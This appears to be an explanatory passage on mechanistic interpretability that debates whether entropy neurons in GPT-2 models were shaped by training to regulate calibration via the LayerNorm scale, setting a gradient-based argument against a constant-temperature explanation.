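A neuron can affect a model's calibration without training having shaped it for that purpose. Similarly, a heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Measurements of total effect cannot show whether training shaped a neuron to affect calibration, because they average absolute changes in loss and would be just as large for a neuron that made predictions worse.

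#### The case for a calibration function

The most persuasive argument comes from the gradient. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the part of the logits that the scale divides, $y$ the correct token, and $\mathbf{o}_y$ the vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for the others. Using the Jacobian of the final normalization, gradient descent changes a final-layer neuron's output weights in proportion to the average over positions of

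$$\frac{n}{\sigma}\left[-W_U^\top(\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{o}_y) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[u] - u_y}{d}\,\hat{\mathbf{x}}\right]$$

The first term is the training signal through the direct path. It almost vanishes in the effective null space, because the unembedding hardly responds to those directions, so only the second term remains there. When the correct token's logit is below the model's weighted average, the second term moves the output weights along the residual stream, which raises the scale, and when the logit is above that average, it moves them the other way.

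So the loss can shape the null-space part of these weights only through the model's confidence. If the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident where the neuron fires, the training signal through confidence averages to zero. This calibration condition arises from ordinary next-token prediction training.

This argument is inferred from the formulas and assumes that the null space already existed while the weights were growing. The experiments fit it reasonably well. The neurons respond to text where copying might fail, and one fires mainly at the start of a repetition, when caution makes the most sense. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating any of the top three neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss, so these neurons help on average.

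#### The case for doubt

The benefit is small, and a much simpler explanation may account for it. Training sets the overall size of the logits, so a trained model should be close to its best temperature on text like its training data. Removing any component that affects the temperature will then raise the loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the temperature below 1, without intervening on any neuron, reduced entropy but increased the loss.

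For a small uniform shift away from the best temperature, the increase in loss is approximately

$$\frac{(\Delta H)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy. Ablating the three neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by about 0.09 nats. If the weighted variance of the logits is between 1 and 3, a uniform shift of that size would cost between 0.001 and 0.004 nats. The measured increase was about 0.1% of the loss, or roughly 0.003 nats. The neurons may therefore do nothing that a constant temperature couldn't do as well.

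Other results count against a dedicated calibration system. In GPT-2 XL, the top neurons have the opposite effect on confidence. In GPT-2 Small, losing them explains almost none of the increase in prediction loss in the model without LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues expect that many other components help regulate confidence.

"Calibration" can also mean different things. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* examines whether the entropy of a model's generated text matches its loss on human text. The temperature that makes them match is not the one that gives the lowest loss. Next-token training optimizes for low loss, so it could produce a neuron that serves that goal well but leaves the model poorly calibrated in this sense.

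The evidence that entropy neurons change confidence through the LayerNorm scale is much stronger than the evidence that they do so where it improves the model's predictions. The comparison with a constant temperature suggested earlier would test the second claim, ideally using the temperature that minimizes the ablated model's loss on separate text. Pythia's public training checkpoints could also be used to test whether the neurons' null-space weights start to grow when the model is overconfident at the positions where these neurons activate.
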